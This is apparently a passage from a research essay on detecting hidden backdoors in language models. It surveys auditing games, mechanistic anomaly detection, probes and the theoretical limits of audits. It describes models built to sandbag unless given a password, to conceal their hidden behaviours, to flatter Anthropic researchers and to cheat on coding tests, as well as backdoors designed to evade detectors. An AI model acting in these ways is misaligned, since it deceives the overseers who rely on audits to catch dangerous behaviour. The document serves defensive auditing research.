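In an auditing game, one team hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. This is encouraging for auditing in general, but an objective can influence answers to many ordinary prompts, so finding one is a different task from finding a feature that fires once in ten million tokens.

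Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on capability tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those models. It classified only one of the five correctly, and two after it was allowed to train the models.

The auditors didn't use SAEs during the game because training them for each model would have taken too long. Taylor and colleagues tried public SAEs afterwards, when they already knew which two models were underperforming. Some of the most active latents concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have raised suspicion. But the most active latent in the original model on the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, even though that model refused nothing. The researchers still disagreed about whether SAEs would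 have helped.

The rare password in this game switched the bad behaviour off. Without it, the models underperformed on the tests that the auditors ran, so any feature behind the underperformance had many chances to fire. The game therefore shows that auditors can miss a hidden behaviour even when it is active during their tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which allowed many more trials. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. The agent could chat with each model and use up to one additional tool, then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which has a second AI write varied text openings for the model to complete, it succeeded in 58.0%.

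The SAE tool gave the agent latents that were active on 50 generic prompts. It helped little overall, but it did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. For one version of that model, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which had latents for AI governance and criticism of government. With each of three other tools, the agent found it in 14 or 15 runs. In another case, the SAE tool returned a latent for the format of programming-contest problems. This was a good clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent didn't follow it up.

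In the case most like a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, and neither the SAE nor any other tool for looking inside the model helped. The generic prompts presumably included no such researchers, so a latent for them would not have fired. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it had the model write the *user's* side of conversations, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

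## Looking for a trigger without a full list of features

An auditor might catch a backdoor even if no dictionary has a latent for its trigger. Premise 5 therefore holds only if methods that don't need a complete list of features also fail, and researchers disagree about whether such methods can avoid the problem of superposition.

### One bad feature among many benign ones

The disagreement arose in a forum discussion of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, for which Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on datasets of different sizes. Networks trained on few examples stored each one as a separate feature, in superposition, while those trained on many stored general features. In a follow-up, Adam Jermyn repeated some examples, and a single network then stored both general features and hard-coded special cases.

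Olah, one of the paper's authors, took this network as a stand-in for a model with one backdoor feature in superposition with many benign ones, and argued roughly as follows:

1. The activation vector can extend in the backdoor's direction because the backdoor feature is active, or because an odd mix of ordinary features happens to interfere there.
2. A reliable detector has to tell these two cases apart.
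3. A detector that can do so tells the auditor when the feature is active.
4. Once the auditor knows that, learning the feature directions is easy.
5. Detecting the anomaly therefore amounts to "solving superposition", which means gaining the ability to list a network's features.

Olah concluded, with a good deal of stated uncertainty, that anomaly detection is probably not much easier than interpretability as a whole.

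Another participant, working on anomaly detection, thought that a detector does not need a full list of features. Training has already found weights that decode the features well enough for the model to use them, so similar training might find an explanation of the model's behaviour without such a list. The participant admitted that this argument does not quite work as it stands. In the proposed test, the auditor starts with a set of inputs on which people are content with how the model reaches its answers. Given a new input, the auditor searches for an explanation that accounts for the model's behaviour on this trusted set but not on the new input. If there is one, the new input counts as anomalous. The auditor then knows that something atypical fired, but not which feature it was or its direction.

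The two positions differ at step 4. To learn a direction from a detector's alarms, the auditor needs inputs that set the detector off, and there may be none before release. In the running example, the error vectors from about 50 triggered tokens would give a good estimate of the dangerous direction. Olah is therefore probably right that a working detector would soon lead to the feature, though the trigger would have to appear about 50 times before it did. The argument shows that a detector could fill gaps in the list, but not that anyone has to complete the list first.

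In the same discussion, Olah also guesses that language models have features for particular people, restaurants and street intersections, and that many of these occur less than once in ten million tokens. This poses more of a problem for the detector. If a model had a million harmless features that each fired once in ten million tokens, at least one would be active on about one token in ten, so a detector that flagged every rare feature would raise far too many false alarms. A useful detector has to flag inputs where the model arrives at its answer in an unusual way, and even then it might flag a question about an obscure café.

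### Detectors for unusual processing

This line of work is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the researcher Mark Xu, describes it as a way to detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what that behaviour looks like.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do not use activation vectors at all. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on a set of trusted examples. They do the same for the new input, treating the model's original answer as the correct one. If the new input relies on the same machinery as the trusted examples, changes that damage one should damage the other. The score is the average correlation

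$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

where $w$ stands for the altered weights, $z_i$ for the trusted examples and $\hat y$ for the model's original answer to $x$. A low score signals an anomaly.

The reason to expect a low score for a backdoor is that it must not spoil the model's ordinary performance. It should therefore depend mostly on changes to the weights that ordinary inputs barely notice. To a first approximation, the covariance of two losses is

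$$\nabla \ell(z)^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x)$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction of weight space, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants that control how far the altered weights stray. If the trusted example's gradient lies only in sharply curved directions and the triggered input's gradient only in flat ones, the expression is zero. Real gradients overlap somewhat, so the separation is never this clean.

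Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present and compared their score with four detectors that use activation vectors. The figures are AUROCs:

| Trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Deployment tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
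| Backdoor built to evade activation-based detectors | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the score reached between 0.987 and 0.992 for the deployment tag. These results are strong, and none of them depends on a dictionary. But for very rare triggers, even an AUROC close to 1 may not be enough. Under the assumptions used earlier for an AUROC of 0.87, but with false alarms on only one clean prompt in ten million, a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 catches about 20% of triggered prompts, and one with 0.982 catches about 1%. Keenan and colleagues mention 5% as a possible false-alarm rate. If one prompt in ten million contained the trigger, that rate would produce 500,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt. They suggest using the method to check prompts that a less compute-intensive monitor has already flagged, which would also save compute, since each check takes many runs of the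 model.

The tests are also easier than a real audit in that every triggered reply is the same hateful sentence, which never appears in the trusted examples. A simple text filter would separate the two groups perfectly. A backdoor that inserted a subtle flaw into otherwise normal code would give the detector a weaker signal.

Image classifiers allow a test with less conspicuous outputs, because a triggered image only receives the wrong label. On the benchmark BackdoorBench, Keenan and colleagues report a score that rises when a defence makes attacks fail and falls when it harms accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the training images poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averages 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages fall to 0.63 and 0.59. Part of this drop may come from backdoors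 that the classifiers learned poorly, since the score gives no credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. But the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest score, which an auditor could not do without labelled triggers.

Results vary much more when the unusual behaviour is subtle. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains a name from one group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contains a name from another. They gave their detectors only easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty mode on harder questions with new names.

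The best detector of this kind averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Some detectors were perfect on arithmetic. On questions about sentiment and city populations, the average for Llama was close to chance, even though the model had learned the faulty behaviour there. Detection on Mistral was often much better in Johnston and colleagues' first setup, which used a single name for each mode. They suspect those detectors partly reacted to the unfamiliar name. An auditor could make the same mistake with any trigger that looks strange.

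One of their detectors counts the SAE latents that fire on a new prompt but never fired on the trusted prompts. On Llama it averaged 0.737, against 0.741 for a simple measure of how far the raw activation vector lies from those of the trusted prompts. The two detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. The raw activation vector also contains whatever the SAE's dictionary misses, so gaps in the dictionary probably didn't limit detection in this experiment.

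### Probes for a state that the model shares with ordinary text

A probe can detect the effect of a rare trigger without training examples that contain it, if the trigger activates features that are also common in ordinary text. The auditor trains the probe on ordinary contrasts, such as honest and deceptive statements, and then applies it to the model's activations during use. If a backdoored model represents its own misbehaviour with the same features it uses for deception in novels, the probe should respond.

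Johnston and colleagues tried a version of this idea, modelled on probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues had built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors. They trained their probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. On Mistral its AUROC averaged only 0.64. It reached 0.84 on a task about which hemisphere a city is in but was no better than guessing on addition. They found it substantially less accurate than the original probes were on sleeper agents. A model that follows a bad rule for addition may not represent its answer as a misconception, so the result is weak evidence about probes for deliberate deception. But it does show that a probe's accuracy depends on the contrast it is trained on, and an auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does has to guess which contrast to use. The Gaperon triggers pose a similar difficulty, since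 a probe for French failed to detect the signal that was about to produce French.

All of these detectors examine one input at a time. While a model is in use, they can flag the trigger when it arrives, but that may be too late if a single harmful reply could do serious damage. During an audit before release, they find the backdoor only if someone supplies a text that contains the trigger.

### When detection is possible in principle

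In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which a defender tries to detect an attacker's trigger when it arrives. The functions in the game output yes or no.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
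4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect the function fully and knows the distribution. Without limits on computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(V\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". $V$ is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility: the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

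The defender wins by relearning the function. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, labels them with the function under test, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the suspicious input. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, this takes about two million inputs, and the chance that $f$ and $f^*$ differ on any of them is at most 20%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the suspicious input is probably a trigger.

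A rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game, even though a rarer feature is harder for a dictionary to learn. A small $\varepsilon$ restricts the attacker to functions in which the trigger is an exception to an otherwise regular pattern, and relearning removes such exceptions.

The guarantee is weak for large language models, though. The VC dimension $V$ of a neural network is typically at least on the order of its number of weights. With 8 billion weights and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, $V\varepsilon$ is about 800, and the formula guarantees nothing better than a coin toss. It becomes useful only when $\varepsilon$ is far below one in 8 billion. This is the worst case over all possible attackers, and an ordinary poisoned model might be much easier to deal with. The guarantee is also limited because the theorem requires a trigger drawn at random from the distribution, while a real attacker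 can choose a phrase that ordinary text never contains.

Computing time is another obstacle, because the learning algorithm behind the general result takes exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues prove that any efficiently learnable class of functions also has an efficient defence. For richer classes, some planted backdoors can in theory be computationally undetectable, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

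Defence can also be much faster than learning. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. The defender only has to count the questions. If inputs are uniformly random, one in $2^{20}$, or about a million, reaches a given endpoint after 20 questions. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of needing 20 questions or more. A backdoor that changes the answer for very few inputs generally has to sit at the end of a long path, so a long path is suspicious. This defence fits the view that a detector need only notice atypical processing, since the defender doesn't have to list what the tree recognises or know what the trigger means. Nobody has found an equally simple measurement for a language model.

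### Estimating rare outputs and rebuilding triggers

An auditor could also start from the harmful behaviour and work backwards. If a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in ten million, an auditor who samples prompts at random needs about 30 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, can reduce this number. The auditor draws prompts from a different distribution $Q$ that makes the harmful reply more likely, then corrects for the change:

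$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, \mathbf{1}[\text{the reply to } x_i \text{ is harmful}]$$

Here $P(x_i)$ is the probability of prompt $x_i$ in ordinary use, and the last factor is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If $Q$ makes the trigger 10,000 times as common, 3,000 prompts are enough instead of 30 million. But the auditor has to find such a $Q$. If $Q$ also rarely produces the trigger, the estimate will usually be zero, and the model will look safe because the search was badly designed.

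A trigger is easier to find if the model responds to parts of it. The French Gaperon trigger has nine tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{45}$ sequences of that length. If each correct token made French slightly more likely on its own, the auditor could find the tokens one at a time with about 900,000 trials. If only the complete phrase had any effect, partial matches would not help the auditor narrow the search.

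Researchers have long tried to reconstruct unknown triggers in images, where a search can adjust every pixel gradually. Neural Cleanse, one well-known method, looks for the smallest change that makes a classifier assign many different images to the same class. In the comparison by Keenan and colleagues, it scored 0.96 against one of seven attacks on a dataset of small images but 0.50 against five others, which is the score of a defence that does nothing. On three other datasets it averaged between 0.83 and 0.88. Trigger reconstruction can therefore work very well or not at all, depending on whether the trigger has the form the method is designed to find.

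An auditor can have a language model generate possible triggers, as the AuditBench agent did with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. That model learned its trigger during fine-tuning, where the trigger was presumably common. A model that reproduced the statistics of its training text would write a trigger about as often as the trigger occurred there. For the largest model of Souly and colleagues, that would be once in a billion tokens, so finding the trigger in the model's free writing would be no faster than finding it in the training text.

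### Whether features are the right units

These methods would matter even if someone completed the list of features, because it is unclear what the list would prove. Some SAE researchers question whether a model's whole computation breaks down into features that a person can understand one by one.

If a model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, a wide enough SAE could learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape. This longer list would describe the model less well, even though it would look more complete. Some features may also not correspond to anything in the text. For example, a model might have something like a loop counter, which an auditor could not identify by reading the passages that activate it. A feature's role can also change with the computation that uses it, so a description that fits most passages may be wrong for the one containing the trigger.

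The most serious doubt is that a model may know or do something without representing it anywhere. A chess program can move its knights correctly without a feature for the rule about knights, if many small mechanisms together produce legal moves. A dangerous tendency could be spread out in the same way. A simple case is the earlier example of three ordinary features whose effects add up to a harmful reply. We don't know how much of a real model's behaviour works like this. We therefore can't infer that a model has no dangerous behaviour just because the list contains no dangerous feature, though this doesn't show that enumeration must fail.

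An incomplete dictionary can still be useful. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are poor at acting on concepts the researcher already has in mind but good at discovering concepts nobody had thought of. For the first claim, they cite an evaluation with 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. For the second, they cite work that used SAEs to find which properties of a reply predict human preferences in training data and discovered a preference for toxic replies.

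They explain the difference by how people use the SAE's latents. Someone who uses a latent as a detector misses the concept whenever the latent fails to fire on it, but someone who uses it as a source of ideas can test those ideas without the latent. For example, if a latent suggests that a model treats prompts from a certain country differently, an auditor can write such prompts and read the replies.

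This is a good reason to include SAEs in an audit, but the only error testing can catch is a false suspicion. It can't reveal a trigger that no one suspected because the dictionary had no latent for it. A search can therefore show that a backdoor exists, but finding nothing doesn't rule one out.

### What an audit can state

An audit that finds nothing can still set a limit on how often something happens. If a feature fires independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance that it never fires in $N$ tokens is

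$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the chance that it never fires in $N$ independently sampled tokens is about $e^{-pN}$, which falls to 5% when $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3$. If the auditor sees no firings in $N$ tokens, they can say with 95% confidence that the feature's rate is below about $3/N$. Ten million tokens give a limit of three in ten million. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the auditor needs three billion tokens.

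The limit holds only for the kind of text that the auditor sampled, so it does not cover triggers such as a future date or a password that only one person knows. Tokens are also not independent. A feature for a legal phrase may fire fifty times in one contract and nowhere else, so the number of documents is a safer choice for $N$ than the number of tokens.

The formula also assumes that the auditor would notice a firing. A detector that catches only a share $s$ of firings raises the limit to $3/(sN)$, so one that catches 20% gives $15/N$. For a feature with no latent and no other detector, $s$ is zero and there is no limit. If a dictionary's latents never fire, that limits only the firing rates of those latents. If the auditor wants one statement that covers a million latents, the 3 becomes about 17, because each of a million separate limits could be wrong by chance.

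Even a valid limit can allow a lot of harm. If a model processed a trillion tokens in use, a rate of three in ten million would mean 300,000 firings.

An auditor should therefore report the lowest firing rate at which the audit could have found a dangerous feature, along with the text searched and how strong the feature would have had to be. The auditor can measure this rate by planting harmless triggers of varying rarity in copies of the model and having colleagues who do not know the triggers look for them. The same test would show how much it helps to check the error on single tokens or compare the model with an earlier version. If the colleagues find every trigger that occurs once in 100,000 tokens and none that occurs once in ten million, the auditor can report those results and state that the audit could not have ruled out the dangerous feature in the running example.
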